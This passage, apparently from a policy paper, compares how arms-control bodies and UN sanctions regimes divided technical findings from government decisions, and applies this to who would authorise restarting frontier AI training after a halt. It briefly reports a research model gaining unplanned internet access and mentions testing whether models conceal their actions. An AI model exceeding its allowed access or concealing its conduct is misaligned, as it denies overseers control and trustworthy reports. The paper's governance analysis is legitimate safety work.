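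The parties to the convention then turned to their own conference, where no state has a veto. At a special session in June 2018 they voted 82 to 24, more than the required two-thirds of votes cast, to have the secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In April 2020 the secretariat's new team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in March 2017. A year later the conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organization.

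The 2018 decision thus let the secretariat make findings on a much more sensitive and highly political question. Governments did not let it impose the penalty, and its experts stayed on rung 2. The team stated that it was not a court and could not make a final ruling on whether Syria had broken the convention.

The decision also shows how pooling can lead to delegation. Syria, Russia and Iran opposed giving the secretariat this job, but a majority of 82 governments voted for it. Few of them can have expected the team to investigate their own armed forces, so the vote is weak evidence of what they would accept for themselves.

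### A data centre that does not name explosions

Of the three treaties, the test-ban treaty gives its technical body the least say. It opened for signature in 1996 but cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several have not, including the United States and China. In the meantime, a preparatory organization in Vienna runs the monitoring network. Stations around the world monitor for explosions underground, underwater and in the air, and some test the air for radioactive particles and gases.

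The stations send their data to an International Data Centre, which works out where and when each event happened and how strong it was. The centre can also filter out events that look natural, such as deep earthquakes. But under the treaty, the member states make the final judgment on whether an event was a nuclear explosion. When North Korea tested a bomb in January 2016, the organization announced an "unusual seismic event" and gave its location, while governments called it a nuclear test.

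This is mostly rung 1, with a small step towards rung 2 when the centre screens out earthquakes. Member states can get the raw data as well as the centre's analysis, so a country with good seismologists can check the analysis or redo it.

If the test-ban treaty enters into force, any party will be able to request an on-site inspection, and an Executive Council of 51 governments will have four days to decide. An inspection will need 30 votes in favour, so an abstention will have the same effect as a vote against. The 30-vote threshold was a compromise, because China had wanted a higher one than the United States did. If two-fifths of each treaty's council supported an inspection, two-fifths opposed it and the rest abstained, the inspection would go ahead under the chemical treaty but not under the test ban.

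The 30-vote rule, which requires the support of 30 of 51 members (59 percent), is demanding even by the standards of the IAEA's board. In 2005, 63 percent of the board's members supported its finding against Iran, which would have met that threshold, but only 54 percent supported the 2025 finding, which would have fallen short.

The test-ban treaty's voting rules change once an inspection is under way. After the inspectors send in their first progress report, they may continue unless a majority of the whole council, 26 governments, votes to stop them. To drill for radioactive evidence, they need 26 governments to vote in favour. The governments that wrote these rules protected the inspectors most at the stage when stopping them would look most like hiding something, and required new approval before the most intrusive step.

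| Technical body | What its experts settle | What governments decide | Rung on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA staff | When to make routine visits and what to conclude from them | Whether a breach is non-compliance and whether to refer it to the Security Council | 2 |
| OPCW secretariat | Whether a chemical attack took place and, in Syria since 2018, who was responsible | Whether to demand or block a challenge inspection, and what penalty to impose | 2 |
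| Test-ban data centre | Where and when an event happened and how strong it was | Whether it was a nuclear explosion and whether to inspect the site | 1, with some of 2 |

### Keeping the decision

Sovereignty costs best explain the upper limit on these bodies' powers. None of the three can make a binding finding that a state is in breach, although they deal with different weapons and grew out of different negotiations. The narrower meaning of sovereignty, in which a state loses it when an outsider's decision replaces its own, fits this record much better than the broader one. States tolerate intrusive inspections of their laboratories and power stations because governments still decide what follows, but they don't let the inspectors' conclusions trigger sanctions.

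The exemption of the five nuclear powers also supports this explanation, since the strongest states kept inspectors away from the weapons they valued most. But the United States, Russia and China accepted the same chemical inspections as everyone else, for weapons they had decided they could do without. What a state stands to lose from a particular decision probably matters more than whether the subject is security.

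Governments made chemical inspections hard to block and test-ban inspections hard to start, although both are security matters. This is also a problem for the view that the security label determines who is in control. The label might help explain why none of the three bodies makes binding decisions, but it cannot explain why their other powers differ.

### Evidence that others can check

A less gloomy explanation, from principal-agent theory, is that governments able to check the evidence have no use for binding decisions by experts. The differences between the three bodies fit this quite well. The harder the evidence is to check from outside, the more governments seem to want an expert opinion with it. Seismic data are easy to share and many countries can analyse them, so the data centre hardly interprets them. Nuclear inspectors see confidential material that other governments are not allowed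 to see, and their agency's staff draw formal conclusions. In Syria, investigators had to weigh witness accounts, munition fragments and chemical samples that few governments could have collected, and the parties asked the experts for a finding on who was responsible.

The same theory, that governments kept the decision only because reports were sufficient, poorly explains what happened after the reports arrived. In 2005 the IAEA's board condemned Iran on evidence it already had in 2003. In 2017 the Security Council had a detailed report on a sarin attack in Syria, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the team that wrote it. The obstacle in both cases was that governments disagreed about what to do. If the theory were right, these failures should have made them reconsider keeping the decision. In 2018 they did give the OPCW more to report on, but they kept the power to penalize a state, and they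 made no similar change at the IAEA.

Governments may have had good reasons for this. The delay over Iran gave European negotiators time to seek a settlement, and an automatic referral in 2003 might have ended the talks. A body that could only decide whether the rules had been broken could not have considered that risk. This supports giving governments discretion over the consequences of a breach, but it is much less clearly a reason to let them vote on whether a breach occurred.

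### Monitoring that reveals too much

Both explanations start from an existing treaty. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that states sign so few because monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. When no level of monitoring does both, rivals keep arming even though an agreement could have saved them the expense. They find this pattern in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. By their estimate, those three arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries.

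An example with invented numbers shows how the harm from what inspectors learn can rule out every workable agreement. Suppose a state gains 2 units by cheating if nobody notices and loses 3 if inspectors catch it. Inspections will deter it only if they catch at least 40 percent of cheating. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 3 units to the state, and that the harm from what inspectors learn is 5 units times the share of cheating they would catch. The state will then accept inspections that catch up to 60 percent, so any that catch between 40 and 60 percent would be both acceptable and effective. If a rival could use the same information to plan an attack, the harm might double to 10 units times that share. The state would then accept inspections that catch no more than 30 percent, which is too little to deter cheating.

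Saddam Hussein's government obstructed UN inspectors in Iraq throughout the 1990s, although by then it had destroyed most of its banned weapons. While looking for weapons, the inspectors also learned about the security forces that kept Saddam in power. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed some of those forces, and American newspapers soon reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on them. Iran made similar accusations against the IAEA in 2025 and suspended cooperation with it soon after the Israeli and American attacks.

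Many of the treaties' detailed rules make sense as attempts to limit what a state has to reveal. Managed access lets a state cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. The 30-vote requirement makes it harder for a rival to use a test-ban inspection to look around a military site. The monitoring stations can detect an explosion from thousands of kilometres away but reveal little else, which may be why governments were willing to fund the network before the treaty had legal force.

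Koremenos's sample contains only treaties that states concluded, so it leaves out the cases Coe and Vaynman describe, in which rivals could not agree on safe inspections and made no treaty. The high rate of on-site inspection in security treaties therefore shows what states accept when they can reach an agreement, and probably overstates how willing they are to accept inspection in general.

But exposing information does not directly affect who votes. In the example above, the information leaks whether experts or governments judge the results. If anything, states have more reason to delegate a decision when only a trusted body may see the evidence. The IAEA already withholds confidential data and publishes a conclusion, but governments have not agreed in advance to be bound by it.

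An AI halt would face the problem of exposure early, because inspectors who could confirm that a cluster of chips was not training a frontier model might also learn how a laboratory trains its models, or get close enough to steal the weights. Counting chips reveals less than examining the code that runs on them, so a treaty could let experts verify the amount of computing fairly freely while restricting their access to the models. That restriction would make it harder to decide whether to resume training, because the decision would depend on what the models can do.

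The three treaties offer less guidance on restarting training. Their technical bodies help establish whether a state has broken a ban, but none of the treaties lets its experts decide when the ban should end. The bans on chemical weapons and nuclear tests have no planned end. Sanctions, moratoriums and export controls that governments meant to be temporary are closer precedents for a decision to lift a restriction.

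## Who decided when earlier security restrictions were lifted

Experts supplied facts in three long disputes over ending a security restriction: the moratorium on nuclear tests of 1958 to 1961, the UN sanctions on Iraq and the UN sanctions on Iran. Iran's was the only case in which an expert report ended restrictions without another vote by governments. The governments had agreed to this partly because each major power kept a way to bring the restrictions back.

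### The nuclear test moratorium

On 31 March 1958, nine days after finishing a large series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. President Eisenhower wanted scientists to establish first whether anyone could detect cheating. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, initially refused because he regarded a test ban as a political matter, not a scientific one (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). He agreed in May, after Eisenhower wrote that such studies were "necessary preliminaries" to carrying out political decisions. Soviet officials took this to mean that the talks were a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans meant that the talks would show whether a treaty was feasible at all.

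The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that July and August, with scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, said that the American scientists had complete authority to treat detection as a purely technical question. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat.

The experts expected little trouble detecting tests in the air or the ocean. Underground tests were much harder, because a buried explosion can look like a small earthquake on a seismograph. The experts also had data from only one underground test, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons. They still agreed on a network of 160 to 170 land stations, which they expected to identify about 90 percent of underground events equivalent to five kilotons or more. They did not settle who would decide whether to send inspectors to a suspicious site.

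The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year from the start of treaty negotiations. His *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) set two conditions for renewing the halt each year after that. The inspection system had to be working, and there had to be "satisfactory progress" on wider arms control. He did not say who would judge whether either condition had been met. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that by December most of the agencies involved were willing to drop the second condition, partly because American negotiators could not tell the Soviets what would satisfy it.

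By then the technical finding was also in doubt. In October 1958, just before the moratorium began, the United States had carried out several more underground tests, and their seismic signals were only about 60 percent as strong as the experts had expected. American seismologists concluded that the Geneva report's findings about five-kiloton explosions were closer to the truth for 20-kiloton explosions. Officials from the White House, the State and Defense Departments and the Atomic Energy Commission decided to reopen the question, but Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data.

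When American and Soviet scientists met in November and December 1959, they could not agree on how to interpret the same seismic measurements. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes a dispute over the formula that links an explosion's yield *Y*, in kilotons, to its seismic magnitude *M*. The Americans used *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*. The Soviets left out the smaller explosions, recalculated some of the other values and arrived at *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*.

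For a one-kiloton test the logarithm is zero, so the formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so this difference mattered a lot for inspectors. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a one-kiloton test, while the Soviets estimated 3,000.

Every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the American group included Hans Bethe, a leading supporter of a test ban, and Albert Latter, a declared opponent. Barth found no instructions telling the Americans to emphasize disagreement, and no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments. The uncertainty was large enough for each side to reach the conclusion its government preferred. The meeting ended with separate American, British and Soviet statements.

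The American estimates turned out to be much too pessimistic. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s seismologists knew the real number was about zero. If governments had let the technical finding settle the matter in 1959, they would have relied on an honest mistake.

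Eisenhower's advisers still considered the matter open. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* records their discussion at the White House that December. George Kistiakowsky, the president's science adviser, said that scientists could describe what a monitoring system could detect, but that policymakers had to decide what kind of agreement to accept. Vice President Nixon asked whether the country should resume testing if Moscow made an offer that Washington found inadequate but the rest of the world found plausible. John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, reported that probably 80 percent of the congressional committee on atomic energy wanted to resume testing right after 1 January.

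On 29 December 1959, President Eisenhower announced that the moratorium on nuclear testing would expire two days later. He declared the United States "free to resume" testing but promised to give notice first (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, 1959). The Soviet government had already pledged not to test unless the Western powers did, as the New Zealand Press Association's *Atom Tests* reported that August.

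No joint commitment remained, yet none of the three governments tested for another 20 months. They were still negotiating, and whichever tested first would take the blame. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

Khrushchev ended the halt in nuclear testing. He told Soviet weapons scientists of his decision at a Kremlin meeting in July 1961, where only the physicist Andrei Sakharov openly objected, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. The Soviet Union announced the decision on 30 August and tested within days, during a crisis over Berlin. On 5 September President Kennedy ordered American underground tests to resume. An American expert panel, which could only advise, had already recommended resuming tests if the Geneva talks made no timely progress.

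No international body had a say, because the control organization that the negotiators had discussed for almost three years had not been set up. According to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Khrushchev had objected that the American plan for it would subject Soviet defence "to the will of a third party".

### Iraq and the reverse veto

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition for ending its sanctions on Iraq. *Resolution 687 (1991)* required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, longer-range missiles and nuclear weapons programme under international inspection. Iraq's imports and exports were subject to separate rules, and MERIP (1995) describes how the Council came to argue over them.

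Paragraph 21 covered the ban on most exports to Iraq, which the Council would review every 60 days in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices", a phrase that could cover almost anything. Paragraph 22 covered the ban on Iraqi exports, mainly oil. This ban would have "no further force or effect" once Iraq had met the disarmament requirements and the Council had approved a plan for compensating victims of the war. Paragraph 22 also required "Council agreement" that Iraq had done everything asked of it, so inspectors would report their findings and governments would decide whether those findings were sufficient.

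A Security Council resolution needs nine votes from the 15 members and no vote against it from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). A veto usually prevents the Council from imposing a measure, but the Iraq sanctions had no expiry date, so one permanent member could keep them in force indefinitely by vetoing any resolution to end them. International lawyers call this a reverse veto. The United States could have kept the sanctions even if every inspector and the other 14 governments had wanted to lift them.

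Russia and France argued in the mid-1990s that the oil embargo should end once Iraq met the weapons requirements. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met only those requirements. By 1998 the IAEA had reported no sign that Iraq could still produce a significant amount of material for nuclear weapons, but this did not lead to any relief from sanctions. Other inspectors still had serious questions about chemical and biological weapons, so the Council never had to respond to a finding that Iraq had fully complied. Iraq had less reason to help the inspectors reach that finding if the sanctions might stay anyway.

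The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. A year later the Council tried to win Iraq's cooperation with a more limited offer, Resolution 1284, which passed by 11 votes to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining (United Nations, 1999). The resolution created a new inspectorate, UNMOVIC. The Council intended to suspend the civilian trade sanctions for 120 days at a time if UNMOVIC and the IAEA reported that Iraq had cooperated "in all respects" for 120 days after the new monitoring system was fully running.

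A favourable report would still not have lifted any restrictions by itself, because the Council had only expressed an intention to act. The Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* points out that nobody had defined cooperation "in all respects", which left room for another dispute like the one over paragraph 22.

An unfavourable report would have had much more force than a favourable one. If either agency reported during a suspension that Iraq had stopped cooperating, the sanctions would return on the fifth working day unless the Council decided otherwise. They would also return if the Council did not renew the suspension after 120 days, so one permanent member could restore them by vetoing the renewal. On the ladder of powers set out earlier, the inspectors would have been on rung 2 for lifting the sanctions but on rung 4 for restoring them, because a report that Iraq had stopped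 cooperating would have taken effect unless governments blocked it.

The Council never used these rules. Iraq refused to let inspectors in until November 2002, and the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, before the inspectors could report either full cooperation or complete disarmament. The United States and Russia then reversed their positions on the sanctions. The United States, which now occupied Iraq, wanted them lifted quickly so that Iraq could sell its oil. Russia, which had pressed for years to lift them, at first insisted that inspectors certify Iraq's disarmament.

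The UN Security Council ended the civilian trade sanctions on Iraq on 22 May 2003 by 14 votes to none, with Syria absent. It did so without any finding from the weapons inspectors, whose mandate formally continued until 2007. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpile of chemical weapons in 1991. The sanctions had therefore outlasted much of the danger they were meant to remove by more than a decade, and they ended only when the United States, which had insisted on keeping them, no longer wanted them.

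### Iran and a report that ended sanctions

Negotiators gave the inspectors a stronger role in the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers (the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and Germany). Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Under the Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, the IAEA's director general would report to the Council once the agency had verified that Iran had taken a list of steps. The provisions of seven earlier resolutions would end when the Council received the report, with no further vote.

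Inspectors could check most of the important steps by counting or looking. Iran had to remove about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), ship most of its enriched uranium abroad and make the core of a reactor at Arak unusable. On 16 January 2016, Yukiya Amano, the director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported that Iran had done what was required. The UN sanctions ended the same day, and the United States and the European Union lifted many of their own.

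Of the three cases, this one comes closest to a technical finding ending a security restriction by itself. But the inspectors had little discretion, because governments had chosen the steps and their consequences six months earlier. As Bradley and Kelley's point about exact mandates would suggest, governments delegated less authority than the dramatic effect implied.

Governments also left off the list the harder question of whether Iran had fully explained its past nuclear work. An expert asked to certify that it had might never have done so. In December 2015 Amano reported that Iran had carried out a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb before the end of 2003, and the agency's board of governors responded by closing its inquiry into that work.

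The deal did leave one broad judgment to the inspectors, but that judgment could only make restrictions end sooner, not later. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute on arms and conflict, describes a later stage called Transition Day, when further restrictions would end. It would arrive eight years after the deal took effect, or earlier if the IAEA reached its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. That conclusion covers a whole country, including activities its government may have hidden, and can take years to reach.

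The International Atomic Energy Agency never reached its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. The UN restrictions on Iran's missile programme still expired on schedule on 18 October 2023, although Iran was by then far outside the nuclear limits in the 2015 deal. Britain, France, Germany and the EU chose to keep the sanctions they were due to lift that day.

### Turning the veto around

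The resolution also included a procedure for restoring the sanctions, known as snapback. Any state in the deal could notify the Security Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted.

Under an ordinary rule, Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions on Iran. Snapback instead required a resolution to keep sanctions lifted, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Any of the three that believed Iran had not complied could therefore restore sanctions with a complaint and a veto, without allies or a finding from the inspectors. Lifting the sanctions, by contrast, had required proof that Iran had complied.

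The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but this did not stop the United States from leaving the deal in May 2018. The United States restored its own sanctions rather than using snapback at that point. Those sanctions needed no one else's approval and badly damaged Iran's economy. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019.

In August 2020 the United States tried to use snapback. In a letter published by the United Nations (2020), it argued that the resolution named it as a participant and that leaving the deal had not cancelled its right to use snapback. Most of the Council treated the American notification as invalid. The rule specified every deadline but did not make clear whether a state that had left the deal could still use it.

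Britain, France and Germany had never left the deal, and they triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed on 19 September with only four votes in favour, so no veto was needed. A week later the Council also rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions until 18 April 2026. The Jewish Virtual Library reproduces that proposal in *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time, three weeks before Resolution 2231 was due to expire.

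A complaint and a failed vote in the Security Council were enough to revive UN sanctions on Iran. The Council did not have to determine that Iran was in significant non-performance, and it did not do so, although JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025) reported that it had.

Iran, Russia and China never accepted that the sanctions were valid, which has made them hard to enforce. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, while the committee that should oversee the sanctions was paralysed (Kossaify, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China opposed reviving the committee and later vetoed an American proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring the sanctions (Gulf News, *Russia and China veto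 US proposal for UN experts*, 2026). By 1 October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor them (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

Snapback could restore the sanctions without a vote because governments had agreed to that in 2015. Giving experts a new mandate to monitor the sanctions required a new vote, which any permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

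### Fixed criteria and a way back

The Security Council's rules on Iraq and Iran differed more in what would happen if governments could not agree than in what inspectors had to do.

| Rule | If the Council adopts nothing | What one permanent member could do |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, ending the oil embargo (1991) | Sanctions stay | Keep them indefinitely |
| Iraq, starting a suspension (1999) | Sanctions stay | Keep them indefinitely |
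| Iraq, continuing a suspension (1999) | Sanctions return after 120 days, or sooner after a bad report | Bring them back |
| Iran, first relief (2016) | Sanctions end when the inspectors' report arrives | Nothing, until it used snapback |
| Iran, snapback (2025) | Sanctions return 30 days after a complaint | Complain, then veto further relief |

The technical trigger for Iran worked because governments had fixed the criteria beforehand and had kept a way to reverse the result, known as snapback. Snapback probably mattered more to the United States than the criteria did. If the Council had lifted the Iraq sanctions permanently and Iraq had then rearmed, Russia or China could have vetoed new ones. A government facing that risk has a good reason to withhold its consent, whatever the inspectors report. Snapback removed most of the risk for Iran, so Washington could give up its veto over when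 relief began. This fits the sovereignty argument well, since states accepted an automatic decision once they could reverse it much more easily.

Precise criteria may partly result from agreement rather than cause it. The six powers and Iran could write an exact list because long negotiations had already settled what each would accept. The Security Council left "in all respects" undefined in 1999 because its members still disagreed about Iraq. Governments can also decline to act on a good technical standard. In the early 1990s, the International Whaling Commission's scientists finished a method for setting safe catch limits, but governments kept the ban on commercial whaling.

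One successful trigger is weak evidence for a general rule, and the relief it brought did not last. But the three cases are still evidence that governments sometimes let a technical finding take effect automatically in security matters. Like the weapons treaties, they give little support to the view that calling something a security matter determines who decides. Governments treated both Iraq's and Iran's programmes as security threats but gave inspectors' reports very different legal effects.

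### How closely these cases resemble an AI restart

The nuclear test moratorium is the closest match to a halt in AI training, because rival powers were restricting themselves and either could resume alone. Once one did, the other followed within weeks. The moratorium also suggests that a halt can continue for a while after its legal basis expires if nobody wants to be the first to break it. Verification might be easier or harder for AI than for underground explosions, but American and Chinese experts could easily repeat the 1959 dispute between American and Soviet experts. If they disagreed about which test results to exclude, each group could reach its government's preferred answer in good faith.

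The scientists in Geneva considered only whether anyone could detect a violation of a test ban. An AI restart panel might also have to decide whether it was safe to resume training, which depends on how systems that nobody has trained yet will behave.

Iraq is a weaker parallel because the Security Council was punishing one state, and the governments that kept the sanctions in force lost little by doing so. If the United States or China blocked a restart, it would hold back its own laboratories as well as its rival's, so an indefinite veto might be less attractive, except to whichever country was behind. But if a halt had no end date, one government could still prolong it after the experts were satisfied.

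The Iran deal is the best model for raising a compute ceiling in steps. Experts could verify that each country had declared its chips, secured its data centres and passed agreed tests, and the ceiling could then rise without a new vote. A finding that frontier training had become "safe" would be more like the broader conclusion, which inspectors never reached for Iran. The 2015 negotiators dealt with that difficulty by adding a date on which restrictions would lift even without that conclusion. In an AI halt, such a date would mean resuming training without a finding that it was safe.

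Snapback would also protect governments less with AI training than with Iran's nuclear program. Iran could not unlearn what it had discovered about enrichment, but inspectors could seal its centrifuges again and other countries could stop buying its oil. Lowering the ceiling on AI training again would prevent the next large run, but neither that nor leaving a halt would undo the last one. Snapback would therefore be useful only if each increase in the ceiling was small enough that governments could tolerate the worst system it allowed.

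## Whether governments would treat restarting AI training as a security matter

The governments that negotiated with Iran all saw its nuclear programme as a security matter, so they could argue directly about tests, dates and vetoes. They have not decided whether frontier AI is also a security matter. American officials restrict AI chips as a military asset, leave most safety decisions to the companies, and discuss model testing with China alongside tariffs. Regulators, diplomats or presidents could therefore end up deciding whether to restart training after a halt.

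Governments' behaviour so far suggests that they would probably accept measuring models as technical work but decide for themselves whether training could resume.

### A restart as a threat to a rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes one of the fullest cases for treating frontier training as a matter of national survival. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a government has a reason to stop a rival from building an AI system far more capable than people. The rival may be able to use the system to dominate everyone else, or it may lose control of the system and cause a disaster that could spread well beyond its borders.

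A state's efforts to stop a rival's AI project could start with espionage and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and escalate to strikes on data centres. Each great power knows its own projects are exposed to such attacks, which should discourage all of them from racing ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

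If they are right, restarting training without a rival's consent could provoke an attack even if experts had certified it as safe. Safety tests mostly address the fear that developers will lose control of a system. A system that passed them would be more useful to the government that owned it, which might alarm the rival even more. Only people with authority over war and peace could settle that.

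The strategy is a proposal by three private citizens, though, and deterrence may be weaker than they expect. A training run is harder to identify than a missile launch because it can look much like other heavy use of a data centre. A government would need good evidence of what its rival was training before it could credibly threaten to stop it, so even under this strategy technical inspectors would have plenty of work.

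American policy on chips reflects a similar fear. The Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China on national security grounds since October 2022. It tightened the rules again on 16 November 2026, three days before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen. The new restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These chips matter to American security largely because of the models they can train and run, so a government that restricts them would probably treat the decision to train with them as a security matter too.

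The US government has been flexible about what it treats as a security matter. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. Because the government was willing to relax this export restriction for a share of sales, the restriction is partly an economic instrument, whatever its legal basis.

Trump's position on the pace of development fits better with treating a restart as a security matter. He has resisted calls to slow down because he thinks slowing down would help China catch up (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). This is Mearsheimer's concern about relative gains, and a head of government who shared it would want to decide personally when a rival could resume training.

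### A refusal on other grounds

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI." This is the best-known American statement on international control of AI, but it is weaker evidence than it appears that governments would treat restarting AI training as a security matter, because Kratsios did not base it on national security. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he objected that international bureaucracies would hold back innovation, protect established companies and take decisions away from nations. He also said AI governance "must be local" because people in different places have different needs.

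Kratsios made the sovereignty argument about a technology he had presented mainly as a source of prosperity. The Trump administration opposes international authority over civilian uses of AI too, so persuading Washington to call a restart a technical decision would not be enough to make it delegate that decision to an international body.

Security was one of the few areas where the administration saw some value in working with others. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, described the administration as "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw potential benefits in coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*. Governments can cooperate in this way without delegating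 authority. The security label seems to have made the administration more willing to talk, but it still objected to outside authority.

### The case for leaving the decision to specialists

A restart panel would have to answer many technical questions. It might test whether a model conceals what it is doing, whether it can help a novice make a dangerous virus, and whether a skilled thief could steal its weights. Diplomats cannot answer these questions, but American and Chinese scientists could run the same test on the same model and compare results. If both governments mainly feared losing control of AI, they would also share an interest in getting the right answer.

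Several governments already have institutes that do such work. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. A few months later, the US Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new British name emphasized security, while the American one emphasized industry. But both institutes stayed in civilian departments and kept testing models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and neither gained or lost the power to stop a company from training.

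The two institutes' name changes are a small test of the claim that labels determine control, and the new names seem to have had little effect. The test is weak because neither institute had any binding authority to lose. In late 2025 the international network of these institutes also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments with different views on AI safety could apparently still agree to work together on measurement, although China is not a member.

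American lawmakers have proposed, but have not enacted, stronger powers for civilian officials. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the publication Transformer, describes three major proposals before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, the closest of these measures to a domestic compute ceiling.

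The Commerce Department already makes national security decisions about AI because it administers the chip restrictions, so placing the regulator there would not necessarily mean treating AI like other regulated industries. The bills are better evidence of who would have the last word, because they would have experts evaluate models but give the government the power to block them.

For now, companies decide when to resume their own training. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes how it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It changed its safeguards and resumed on 1 October without asking a government for permission. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

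Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended this division of labour that same week. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) quotes him as agreeing that people at the laboratories have to accept responsibility. When asked about executives who feared losing control of their models, he said they should slow down. But he said the administration reserved the right to intervene if a laboratory pressed ahead despite safety concerns. The government's reviews of new models were voluntary, but it could apparently make them less so.

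OpenAI's pause is poor evidence of what would happen after an international halt. The company could restart on its own because no law or treaty had stopped it. Its pause lasted 11 days, did not bind its competitors and hardly affected the balance between the United States and China. Once governments had agreed to stop everyone, a company would need their permission to restart, and its engineers' opinion would be only part of the evidence.

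### How existing agreements leave security out

Governments have been able to agree on rules for civilian AI partly by excluding national security. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it still covers a system sold to both hospitals and armies, or a military system that someone later puts to civilian use.

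For civilian models, the Act treats very large training runs as a product safety question. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose for a halt. A panel of independent scientists can alert the European Commission when it suspects that such a model poses a serious risk. The Commission decides whether to investigate, and can ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model and fine it for refusing. Even for civilian products, the scientists' powers are those on rungs 2 and 3 of the ladder set out earlier.

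The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law excludes national defence entirely. It also lets a party exempt activities that protect its national security, as long as the party respects international law and its own democratic institutions. The convention mostly excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, and the EU AI Act has a similar exception for work done before a product reaches the market. Neither text creates an authority to decide whether a company may begin a training run.

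The United Nations also excluded military matters from the mandate of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which it created in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Their reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so the panel may describe evidence about dangerous models but has no mandate to recommend stopping or restarting training. Even with these limits, the United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026, while China voted in favour.

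These three texts suggest that governments readily treat AI as a technical matter once they have excluded military questions. A halt on training could not make the same exclusion. If a treaty stopped civilian laboratories but exempted training for national security, either side could continue by moving its researchers into a defence ministry. General-purpose models make this easy, because the same training run can produce a system that writes software for a bank and plans operations for an army.

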